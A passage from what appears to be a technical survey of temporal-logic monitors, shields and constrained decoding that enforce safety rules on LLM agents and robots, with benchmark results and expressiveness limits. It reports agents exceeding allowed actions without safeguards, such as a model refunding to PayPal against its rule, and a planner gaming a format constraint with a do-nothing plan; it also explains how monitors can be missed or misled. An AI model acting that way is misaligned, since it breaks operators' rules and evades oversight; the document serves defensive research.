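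Here xₜ is the next token and x₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it. A small statistical model estimates the last factor, which is exactly zero when no valid plan remains. A poor estimate can therefore make plans worse but can't allow an invalid one.

Their constraints were mostly goals and physical preconditions, such as opening a dishwasher before putting a plate in it. Llama 3 8B succeeded on 21.3% of one set of household tasks with no constraints, 81.7% with masking and 90.4% with the estimate. Searching the automaton without any language model succeeded on 83.8%, so the constraints contained much of the solution. When the researchers enforced only the format of the plan, success fell to 1.4%, because the model wrote the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors and achieved nothing. A robot that does nothing never breaks rules such as the badge rule, so enforcing them might have a similar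 effect if nothing in the constraint requires progress.

A rule about actions doesn't specify individual tokens, so the obvious approach is to combine an automaton for the text format with one for the actions. For a typical task, this product automaton had 350 million states and would have needed 107 terabytes of memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues instead kept the two automata separate and advanced the action automaton only when the model completed an action, which reduced this to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

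*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) combines an LTLf automaton with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once. It masks steps that would break a rule and ranks the remaining candidates partly by the automaton's structure. It was tested on text generation and on labelling sequences of images, not on planning.

### Agent-C

A tool call contains arguments, such as an order number or an email address, and many rules depend on them. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for such rules. Its rule language has five predicates:

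- *Forall*: every call to a tool meets a condition
- *Exists*: some call to a tool meets a condition
- *Before*: a call to one tool requires an earlier call to another
- *After*: a call to one tool requires a later call to another
- *Seq*: calls to two tools occur in a given order

Conditions can compare arguments, refer to the outputs of earlier calls and look up current data, such as who owns an order. If the hospital robot's actions were tool calls, its badge rule could be:

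Before(enter_ward(robot = r₁), True, scan_badge(robot = r₂), r₁ = r₂)

A single rule with *After* can match medicines by name and require the robot to deliver each one it picks up, whereas LTL needs a separate pair of propositions for each medicine. However, no predicate can refer to the very next step, so the spill rule would require extending the rule language.

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can refer to "every" and "some" point in time directly. The badge rule becomes:

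∀t. tool(t) = enter_ward → ∃t′ < t. tool(t′) = scan_badge ∧ robot(t′) = robot(t)

It then adds the calls made so far as fixed facts, the proposed call, and a requirement that the session end at some point, leaving later calls open. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, tests whether any choice of later calls would satisfy all the constraints. If none exists, the proposed call would permanently violate the rules. Because Z3 checks all the rules together, it can also detect conflicts like the one between the two booking rules.

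With an open model, whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C generates a call as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and samples it again.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any current data that the rules mention.
4. Z3 tests the call. If it finds a compliant continuation, the call goes ahead.
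5. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes everything back to the tool's name and samples again, with penalties that discourage the same violation.

After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message in the model's context instead. Z3 runs only on complete calls, so an unfinished call gets only the type check. If Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C rejects the call. When the model tries to finish, Z3 checks whether the session can end normally at that point. If it can't, Agent-C ends it with an error status. Kamath and colleagues' soundness theorem for whole sessions covers only those that end normally.

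Closed models such as GPT-5 don't allow this kind of editing. For them, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again, which makes it much closer to an ordinary monitor. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B. Neither method broke any rules, but the model completed 42.1% of retail tasks with editing during generation and 36.5% with repeated prompting. Editing also used about 40% fewer output tokens.

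The main tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. *Conformance* is the percentage of runs that followed the policy, and *utility* is the percentage that both followed it and completed the task. AgentSpec enforces hand-written rules when particular tool calls trigger them, while DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether the agent is following a policy written in English.

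| Model | Safeguard | Shop: conformance | Shop: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
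| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 23.5% | 11.3% | 34.7% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaGuard | 69.2% | 7.2% | 65.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | AgentSpec | 85.8% | 29.4% | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent-C | 100% | 42.1% | 100% | 39.3% |

As with the Safety Chip, perfect conformance follows largely from the design. Utility also rose for every model, though by less than five points for GPT-5 and Claude. Part of the rise comes from the definition of utility, which excludes runs that break the policy. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues didn't run AgentSpec or DynaGuard with the closed models, so the table doesn't show how much of Agent-C's advantage would remain with those models.

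They also wrote 17 tasks for each business in which the customer tried to get something the policy forbids. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the shop runs, and GPT-5 did so in 3.9%. In one case, Claude tried to refund a credit-card purchase to a customer's PayPal account, although its prompt contained the rule against this. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request.

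### Shields as solutions to a game

Suppose the hospital robot needs two steps to stop from full speed. No rule forbids full speed, but if a spill appears while the robot is at full speed, every available action breaks the spill rule. To prevent such situations, a designer can treat the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step the environment produces an event, such as a spill, and the robot then chooses an action. The robot wins if it never breaks a rule, whatever the environment does.

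For safety rules, a program can solve the game by elimination. It starts with all the states in which no rule is broken. It then removes every state in which the environment can make a move after which no robot action leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The first round removes full speed, and later rounds remove any state from which the robot can't avoid reaching full speed. The shield then permits only actions that lead to the remaining states. If the program removes the robot's starting state, no shield can enforce the rules in that environment.

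*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two ways to apply a shield to agents that learn by trial and error. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while a post-shield lets it choose and replaces an unsafe choice. The shields can also use probabilities, for example by permitting an action only if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets the limit, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones. The designer must supply a model of the environment and a function that maps each observation to a state of that model.

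*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) presents a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that follows commands in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into a string of 17 bits. Eight bits describe which feet touch the ground now and next, two give the gait, four the speed, and three control turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the environment, including terrain, slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery level and whether something has disturbed the robot.

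Their rules are LTL formulas in which comparisons between these numbers take the place of atomic propositions:

- G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- G(slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)
- G(disturbance = 1 → F gait = walk)

The specification can also include assumptions about the environment. One is that the slope changes by at most two units per step, so the shield does not have to handle a sudden cliff.

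The solution is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its current state and its latest input. Its input is the proposed action and the sensor readings, and its output is the action the robot will perform. If the proposed action is safe, the machine passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it computes a replacement with a function that the synthesis program has already proved correct for every possible reading. Claude then explains the correction in English in a further call.

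Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four simulated robots. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when following a person's commands and 560 times when Claude planned; with it, they never did. The comparison exaggerates the shield's advantage over prompting, because none of the language models had access to the formal rules. When the planner received explanations of earlier corrections, its unshielded violations fell to 356. In longer runs, the explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%.

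Another test used vague or playful commands, such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo." The shield intervened about 7% of the time, and the robots' average speed was about a third lower than without it.

The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of the 20 milliseconds available at 50 steps per second. That is plausible because the machine mostly looks up entries in a table. The paper's figure of 3.6 milliseconds per translation by Claude is much harder to believe, since a call to a hosted model of that size normally takes far longer. A real robot would therefore probably receive new commands much less often than 50 times a second, although the shield could still check its movements at that rate.

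### The same game for tool calls

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to agents that call tools. The agent chooses a call, and the environment chooses the result. In the paper's travel-booking example, the agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres, and must eventually make the booking. Solving the game shows which tools are unsafe at each point and which bring the agent closer to meeting its remaining obligations, so if the agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR's message includes the exact distance check to make first.

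MENTOR can give this advice as text or, with open models, change the token probabilities directly. It sets the probability of unsafe tool names to zero and raises that of useful ones, with a larger increase each time the agent ignores them. It still checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of its runs. With text advice, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40% on retail tasks and from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. On another set of tasks, the open model Gemma 4 scored 51% alone, 28% with DynaGuard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Agents under the other safeguards often repeated blocked calls because they got no advice on how to proceed. Changing the probabilities helped Llama 3.1, which often failed to act on text advice. On a separate benchmark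 of bank and healthcare tasks, however, text advice worked better for every model.

### How hard the computations are

Testing whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. The test needs only an amount of memory polynomial in the formula's length, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Model checking also takes exponential time in the length of the formula. Synthesis is harder because the program must find a response to everything the environment might do. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) gives the standard result that synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a specification of size n. That is about four billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

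Designers can avoid this growth by restricting the form of their rules. The best-known restricted form is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". As *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) explains, GR(1) allows conditions on the initial state, conditions relating each step to the next, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. Each can be an assumption about the environment or a requirement on the system. Synthesis then takes time exponential in the number of propositions, or polynomial time if that number is fixed.

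The hospital robot's rules fit this form with minor rewriting. The spill rule already relates one step to the next. For the badge rule, the designer adds a proposition that records whether the robot has scanned. For the delivery rule, another proposition, *pending*, records whether a delivery is due, and the requirement becomes G F ¬pending. This version assumes the robot runs indefinitely. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) mentions another way to handle deliveries, a synthesis method for sets of rules of the form G(φ → F ψ), which also takes only exponential time.

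At the sizes in these experiments, the rules themselves are easy to handle. The hospital robot's three rules need nine automaton states, and SELP's much more complex tasks averaged about 350 states and over 20,000 transitions. Descriptions of the environment grow much faster. SafeTap's 37 bits allow about 137 billion combinations of action and sensor readings at a single step. Rodríguez and Sánchez keep this manageable by reasoning about whole numbers, so that "speed ≤ 3" is one condition rather than a pattern of bits. They report that synthesis was practical at these sizes but don't say how long it took. They chose not to synthesize the robot's entire controller because a model detailed enough to plan its movements would be too large, and a simpler one would make the robot too cautious or leave out too much of the physical world.

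## Which safety rules can linear temporal logic state, and which can it not?

Most rules in the systems described so far take one of a few simple forms, each of which is short to write in LTL. The ten rules that Yang and colleagues gave their robot for shelving a book were two invariants, two ordering rules, five triggers and a limit on visits to the hallway, which was the only rule that needed a long formula. Xiao and colleagues use the same forms for agents that handle money.

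| Shape | Rule | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | never pick up the phone | G ¬phone |
| Ordering | check the policy before any refund | ¬refund W check |
| Response | after visiting the hallway, visit the statue | G(hallway → F statue) |
| Immediate response | stop at the next step after a spill | G(spill → X stop) |
| Lasting ban | after a money-laundering check, never change the file | G(audit → G ¬modify) |

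Xiao and colleagues also constructed traces that break such rules even though each call is acceptable on its own. A guard that checks one call at a time misses all these violations, while an automaton catches them.

### The exact limit

Kamp's theorem, from a 1968 doctoral thesis, establishes which rules a temporal logic of this kind can state. As given in *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014), it shows that a logic with the operators "until" and "since" can express the same properties as first-order logic over ordered moments. In that first-order logic, variables stand for steps, and a formula can test a proposition at a step, compare the order of two steps, and use "for every step" and "for some step". Agent-C's translation of the badge rule has this form, except for the part that compares the two robots.

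The 1980 paper that added "until" to LTL showed that forward-looking operators are enough, so LTL does not need "since", which refers to earlier steps. De Giacomo and Vardi apply this result to finite traces. If a designer can word a rule using only propositions, "every step", "some step", "before" and "after", it can be written as an LTL formula, although the formula may be long.

Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula, the satisfiability problem, is PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic. It is much harder for first-order logic, where it is nonelementary, as Wolper (1983) notes in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

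Regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of sequences, offer another way to describe this limit. An ordinary regular expression can put patterns one after another, offer alternatives, and use a star to repeat a pattern any number of times. A star-free expression has no star, but it can use complement, meaning "every sequence that does not match". LTLf formulas can describe exactly the same sets of traces as star-free expressions. Many patterns with a star have a star-free version. For example, "φ at every step" is the complement of "some step without φ". But no star-free expression matches exactly the traces of even length. Finite automata can recognize the sequences described by any regular expression, so a monitor's automaton could check some rules, such as even length, that no LTLf formula can state.

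### Every second step

Wolper's example is the property that p is true at every second step. Suppose the hospital robot must report its position at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and may also report at the steps in between. An automaton for this rule needs two states to track whether a report is due, plus a third for a broken rule. A tempting formula is:

report ∧ G(report → X ¬report) ∧ G(¬report → X report)

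This is too strict, because it forbids the robot from reporting at two steps in a row.

Wolper proved that no correct formula exists. The proof uses traces in which the robot reports at the first i steps, misses one report, and then reports forever. Wolper showed by induction that any formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n. But the missed report falls at step i + 1, so the trace satisfies the rule when i is odd and violates it when i is even. The formula is therefore wrong about some of these traces. Intuitively, n "next" operators can't refer to a gap more than n steps away. The operators F, G and U can, but they can't specify how many steps away it is.

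De Giacomo and Vardi's linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) fills this gap by putting regular expressions inside temporal formulas. ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting now matches ρ and leads to a step where φ holds. The reporting rule becomes ¬⟨(true; true)\*⟩¬report, which requires a report at every step that is an even number of steps from the start. LDLf can state everything that finite automata can check, and testing satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete, as Smith and Vardi (2021) also note in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. However, LDLf is harder to read, and De Giacomo and Vardi suspect that people avoid regular expressions as a specification language because they seem too procedural and low-level.

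A designer can also stay in LTL by having the labelling function supply a proposition *odd*, which is true at odd-numbered steps. The rule is then G(odd → report). Few safety rules mention odd and even steps, but the same limit affects devices with a single on/off button. If a pump starts switched off, "leave the pump off" means "press the button an even number of times", which LTLf can't state with the proposition *press* alone. With a proposition *pump_on*, the rule is G F ¬pump_on, which on a finite trace means the pump is off at the last step.

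### Counting to three

LTL can count up to a fixed number, but each extra unit makes the formula longer. Yang and colleagues' rule was "you can visit hallway at most three times". Their formula states that four visits never happen, and its structure is easier to follow if built up in stages. Let Vₙ mean "at least n visits from now on":

- V₁ = F hallway
- Vₙ₊₁ = F(hallway ∧ (hallway U (¬hallway ∧ (¬hallway U Vₙ))))

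Each stage requires the robot to be in the hallway, leave it, and later complete n more visits. The rule is ¬V₄, which contains 13 references to the hallway when written out. A limit of n visits requires 4n + 1 references, so a limit of a hundred requires 401.

Replacing the second line with the equivalent F(hallway ∧ F(¬hallway ∧ Vₙ)) reduces the 13 mentions to seven, but the formula must still grow with the limit. According to a generalization of Wolper's theorem in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), a formula with temporal operators nested n deep can't distinguish between different numbers of repetitions of a block when both numbers exceed n. A formula that permits three visits and forbids a fourth therefore needs at least three levels of nesting, and a limit of a hundred visits needs at least a hundred levels.

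The automaton also grows, though a single rule causes no difficulty. A limit of three visits to one place needs eight states: one before the first visit, two for each visit (during and after), and one for a broken rule. But if five places each have a limit of three, the combined automaton can need 7⁵ + 1 = 16,808 states.

Some counting rules have no fixed limit, such as "never issue more refunds than approvals". No finite automaton can check this rule for sessions of every length, because the difference between the two counts can grow without bound. LDLf can't express it either. A program can check it with one integer variable.

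### Refunds to the card that paid

As with the medicines, LTL needs a separate pair of propositions for each card, but a shop doesn't know its customers' card numbers in advance.

First-order temporal logic can state the rule for all cards at once, as ∀c (¬refund(c) W pay(c)). But no algorithm can determine, for every formula of this logic, whether some trace satisfies it. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) studies restricted versions for which the question is decidable. Another extension, the freeze quantifier, stores a value at one step and compares it with values at later steps. For some versions covered in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, satisfiability is decidable but not primitive recursive, so the running time outgrows even a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the formula's size.

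LTL modulo theories takes a different approach by replacing propositions with statements about data, such as x > 5. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, allow formulas to use the current value of a variable x and its next value, ○x. They don't allow temporal operators inside quantifiers, so the formula with ∀c above is not available. For a session with one paying card, however, a designer can add a variable *paid* that never changes:

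G(○paid = paid) ∧ G(pay → card = paid) ∧ G(refund → card = paid)

The first part uses a weak version of ○, so the equation is true at the last step, where no next value exists. The other two parts tie the payment and the refund to the same number.

All the extra power comes from the next-value terms. Geatti and colleagues prove that every formula without them reduces to ordinary LTLf over suitable propositions. A formula that uses them can state Wolper's property by defining a counter with ○x = x + 1 and requiring p whenever x is even.

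Adding data comparisons to the logic makes satisfiability semi-decidable, provided the underlying theory of data is decidable. If some trace satisfies the formula, the procedure will eventually find one, but if none does, it may run forever. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (2023) studies restrictions that avoid this. A monitor can still compare two card numbers when the agent proposes a refund. The problem arises when a program must reason about every possible continuation, as it does when it searches for conflicts between rules or tries to detect a permanent violation early.

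SafeTap, the shield for four-legged robots, avoids undecidability by giving every quantity a fixed number of bits. Its rules could in principle be written in ordinary LTL, but Rodríguez and Sánchez consider that neither scalable nor readable. For example, they assume that the slope changes by at most two units per step. Slope has five bits, which allow 32 values, so a propositional formula that listed every permitted pair of consecutive slopes would contain 154 of them. Synthesis remains doubly exponential in the worst case, with a further exponential in the number of bits.

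### Ten minutes and half a metre

LTL measures time in steps, not minutes. In Xiao and colleagues' system, "next" means the agent's next action, which might come a millisecond or a day later. Suppose the hospital robot must deliver antibiotics within ten minutes of picking them up. If every step lasts one second, a designer can write this rule with 600 nested "next" operators, but if steps vary in length, no formula that uses only *pick* and *deliver* can state it.

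Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to the operators, so the rule that every pickup must be followed by a delivery within 10 minutes becomes G(pick → F≤10 deliver). Formulas stay short and readable, but the system needs a reliable clock, and computing with them is harder.

Signal temporal logic also replaces propositions with inequalities over measured quantities, such as G(distance > 0.5) for a robot that must stay more than half a metre from people. It can be used to calculate the margin by which a rule is met or broken, as well as whether it is met. For "always", this is the smallest margin along the trace. If the measured distances are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 metres, the robot satisfies the rule with 0.1 metres to spare. A planner can use this margin to choose between safe routes. However, a person could come closer between two measurements, so the check can miss a violation if the sampling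 rate is too low.

### What is likely, and what remains possible

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, so it can't state a limit on the probability of an event. Suppose a hospital accepts at most one dropped medicine in 10,000 deliveries. Whether the robot drops the medicine in one delivery doesn't show whether it meets that limit. Probabilistic temporal logics can state the limit as P≤0.0001(F drop), where P is the probability over all possible executions. Checking it requires a probabilistic model of the system. Engineers can measure how often a gripper slips, but the rate at which a language model chooses a risky route may change with every new model or prompt.

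LTL also can't require that an outcome remain possible. The delivery rule still counts as satisfiable after the robot has dropped the antibiotics down a lift shaft, so a hospital might want a stronger rule that some way to deliver a medicine must remain while the robot carries it. Branching-time logic can state this rule as AG(carrying → EF deliver), where A means "on every possible continuation" and E means "on some possible continuation".

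No LTL formula can replace the branching rule, because a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do. Suppose a robot carrying a medicine can circle the corridor forever or turn off to deliver it at any time. This system satisfies the branching rule. If we remove the option to turn off, the only remaining trace is the one in which the robot circles forever. That trace was already possible, so every LTL formula that held before still holds, but delivery is now impossible and the branching rule fails.

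De Giacomo and Vardi give a related example from planning. LTL can require that an action's precondition was true whenever the action happens, but it can't state that the action is available whenever its precondition is true, because a trace contains only what happened. To check branching rules, a monitor therefore needs a model of what else the robot could have done, in addition to the trace.

### Information leaks

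*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) shows that neither LTL nor the standard branching-time logics can express hyperproperties, which are rules that compare executions. A rule against leaking private information can be of this kind. Suppose a robot tells visitors its destination when it carries vitamins but refuses when it carries HIV drugs. Neither conversation breaks a privacy rule on its own, but a visitor who knows both patterns can infer a patient's diagnosis from the refusal. Whether information leaks depends on what the robot would have said if it had carried something else, so a rule against the leak must compare executions.

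HyperLTL adds quantifiers over whole traces. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives this formula for a requirement called observational determinism:

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two executions, l is the input that an observer may know, and o is what the observer sees. If l is the same in both executions, o must be the same at every step.

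This rule suits an ordinary program better than a language model, which may word the same answer differently each time. The robot would then violate the formula without leaking anything. Generalized noninterference allows such variation. For any two executions, it requires a third that combines the secrets of the first with the known input and observations of the second, so whatever the observer sees must also be possible with other secrets.

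Mixing "for all" and "there exists" makes HyperLTL formulas harder to analyze. Testing satisfiability is no harder than for LTL when a formula uses only one kind of trace quantifier, but it is undecidable for formulas of the form "for all executions there exists another". It remains undecidable over finite traces, according to *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* (2023). Model checking is still decidable, but Finkbeiner notes that each switch between the two kinds of quantifier adds another exponential to the complexity.

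Designers can approximate a rule against leaks with one about a single trace, such as G(read_secret → G ¬send_outside), which forbids all outside messages once the agent has read a secret. This blocks many harmless messages, since most of them don't contain the secret. A narrower rule could block only messages that contain the secret text. Xiao and colleagues use this kind of text matching to follow untrusted data through an agent's calls, but they acknowledge that it doesn't track information the model has paraphrased.

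### What the extensions cost

| Language | Rule it can state | Computation | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDLf | report at every second step | satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as for LTL | users who can read regular expressions |
| LTLf modulo theories | refund only the card that paid | satisfiability test may never end | access to data values |
| Metric temporal logic | deliver within ten minutes | satisfiability takes exponential space with whole-number times, and is undecidable in general with continuous time | a clock |
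| Signal temporal logic | stay half a metre from people | satisfiability is undecidable in general | accurate sensors and sensible thresholds |
| Probabilistic branching-time logic | drop at most one medicine in 10,000 | checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model | reliable probabilities |
| Branching-time logic (CTL) | keep delivery possible | checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula | a model of every available action |
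| HyperLTL | reveal nothing about the patient | satisfiability is undecidable in general | several executions to compare |

The figures for the two branching-time logics look low because they cover only the checking of a given model. Building that model is usually harder, and it may have an enormous number of states.

### Moving counters and data into the propositions

Current systems for tool-calling agents avoid most of this overhead by computing counts and comparisons in ordinary code. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent builds its rules from *interaction predicates*, deterministic tests that use the proposed call, the session state and a fixed parameter. One kind tests a discrete condition, such as whether the agent is calling a given tool or whether an argument equals a stored value. The other compares a number with a bound. The number might be the size of a refund, the number of calls to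 a tool, the tokens used so far or the time since an event.

The limit "at most two transfers" becomes G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2). The program updates the counter and the automaton receives only "true" or "false", so raising the limit to 200 changes one number and adds no states. For the card rule, the program can store the card number when the customer pays, and the formula can be G(Call(refund) → Match(card, paying_card)). In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the agent proposes a $50 refund when the limit is $42. The predicate Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 is false, so the monitor blocks the call.

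This works because the program can evaluate every predicate from the current call and the stored state. The remaining formula is ordinary LTLf, as Geatti and colleagues' result about next-value terms suggests. Agent-C instead keeps data in its logical constraints and has to call a solver for each proposed action.

If a counter is kept outside the automaton, the monitor may detect conflicts too late. Suppose an agent may make at most two transfers and must make a transfer after every order. It has already made two transfers and now proposes another order. If a single automaton counted the transfers in its own states, it would have no path to an accepting state after this order, so the monitor would block it. An automaton that receives Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2 as a proposition doesn't encode the fact that the count can only rise. It still has a path on which the agent makes another transfer and stays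 within the limit, so the monitor allows the order, and the agent then can't make the required transfer without exceeding the limit.

Xiao and colleagues partly address this by adding arithmetic facts when they test their rules for conflicts before deployment. One such fact is that a count can't be at most 5 and above 7 at the same time. But each fact covers only a single moment, so it doesn't describe how a count changes between steps.

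ContrAgent can compute the time since an event, but it evaluates its predicates only when something happens at the interface. That is enough for "no refund more than 30 days after purchase", because the monitor can check the date when the agent proposes the refund. But the monitor could fail to catch a violation of "deliver within ten minutes", because a robot that stands still might produce no event when the deadline passes. The system would need a timer that adds events.

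### Careful, harmful and other vague words

The rule "Never do anything harmful" has a simple temporal structure, G ¬harmful. The hard part is determining when *harmful* is true, and none of the richer logics above helps with that.

One option is to replace the vague word with measurements. SafeTap turns "slippery" into one of four terrain codes, and it turns the requirement that the robot stabilize after high speed into two thresholds, above 10 and at most 5 on a 16-level scale. Anyone can check these conditions, but they cover only the dangers the designers thought of. For example, a robot can drive slowly on a dry floor and still knock over a patient's drip stand.

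The other option is to have a language model judge whether an action is harmful and use its answer as the proposition. This covers many more situations, but the automaton then relies on the same kind of fallible judgement the safety layer was meant to replace. If the judge labels a harmful action harmless, G ¬harmful still holds on the recorded trace.

Xiao and colleagues' results give some idea of how much unsafe behaviour precise predicates can catch. They applied ContrAgent to 571 records of agents' behaviour, 301 of them unsafe, using rules derived from a list of ten types of risk. It found 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. The unsafe records it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant rather than which tools the agent called or in what order.

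## What exactly is guaranteed, and on what assumptions?

A monitor that enforces LTL rules gives a conditional guarantee. No execution breaks a rule, provided that four conditions hold:

- The labelling function returns the right propositions at every step, and the monitor correctly predicts which propositions a proposed action will make true.
- Every action that could break a rule passes through the monitor.
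- At least one safe action is always available.
- The formulas mean what their authors intended.

For a safety property such as the badge rule, the proof is by induction. At the start, the robot hasn't broken the rule. If it hasn't broken the rule by step i, the monitor permits only actions that leave the rule unbroken, so the robot hasn't broken it by step i + 1 either. The induction can fail at any step where a label is wrong, an action bypasses the monitor or no safe action is available. The proof concerns only the formula as written, so it doesn't cover the condition about meaning.

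Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. They describe monitors' guarantees as covering single steps or short horizons. The induction has no length limit, but its conditions must hold at every step, which becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

Xiao and colleagues write some of the conditions into the rules as contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent, and a session satisfies it if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service supplies invalid data, an excessive refund doesn't violate the contract. The shop still loses the money, but separating the assumption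 from the guarantee helps an operator find out whether the agent or the service was at fault.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if its only response to a violation is to halt the program. Such a monitor has access to the steps of one execution so far and to nothing else. Schneider drew three consequences:

1. The rule must be one that each execution satisfies or violates on its own. This excludes rules against information leaks, which compare executions.
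2. If the execution so far violates the rule, the monitor must halt it, even if later steps could put things right, because the program might stop before taking them.
3. If the monitor rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Every rule that meets these requirements is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, which takes a two-state automaton. Basin (2012) gives another example, access rules that depend on past events, and the badge rule is one of these.

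The delivery rule fails the second requirement. The trace violates the rule from the pick-up until the delivery. To prevent that violation, a halting monitor would have to stop the robot as it reached for the medicine, so the robot would never deliver anything.

A time limit can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Schneider points out that "no user waits forever" has no bad prefix, while "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" does. "Deliver within ten minutes" is likewise a safety property. But Schneider also notes that monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, a monitor can't enforce the ten-minute limit by halting the robot after nine minutes, because time keeps passing.

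Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can do more than halt a program. Their *edit automata* can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. An edit automaton must be *sound*, so the actions it lets through satisfy the rule. It must also be *transparent*, so if an execution already satisfies the rule, the automaton leaves it unchanged or replaces it with an equivalent one. The monitor that stops every pick-up is sound but not transparent, because it also stops pick-ups that the rule allows.

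Suppose an agent must confirm every refund to the customer. An edit automaton can hold back the refund until the agent writes the confirmation, then release both. If the agent never writes one, the refund never happens. The automaton therefore enforces G(refund → F confirm), a liveness property. More generally, Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable *infinite renewal property*. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. These properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

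Holding back an action works only if the planner can continue without it. An agent may need the result of one tool call before it can choose the next, and a robot can't carry on with its plan while the monitor holds back the pick-up. Inserting an action works only if the monitor can generate that action itself. It can send a standard confirmation, but it can't insert a delivery unless it can plan the route to the ward. The monitors described earlier keep the session open instead, which helps only if the language model then proposes the missing action. If the model runs out of steps first, the delivery rule remains broken.

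### Dead ends

In these theories, halting is nearly always safe. Ligatti and colleagues found only one computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce, the property that every execution violates, even one with no actions. But halting may not be safe for a robot, because it remains in the building and events continue to affect it after it stops.

Suppose the hospital robot charges at a dock in the pharmacy, and a corridor separates the dock from the ward. Every time step away from the dock uses one unit of battery, even if the robot stands still. The battery may be empty only at the dock, so the rule is G(empty → dock). The robot sets out with three units.

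| Step | Place | Units left | Trace so far | Can the robot still obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock | 3 | satisfies the rule | yes, by staying |
| 2 | corridor | 2 | satisfies the rule | yes, by turning back |
| 3 | ward | 1 | satisfies the rule | no |
| 4 | corridor or ward | 0 | violates the rule | no |

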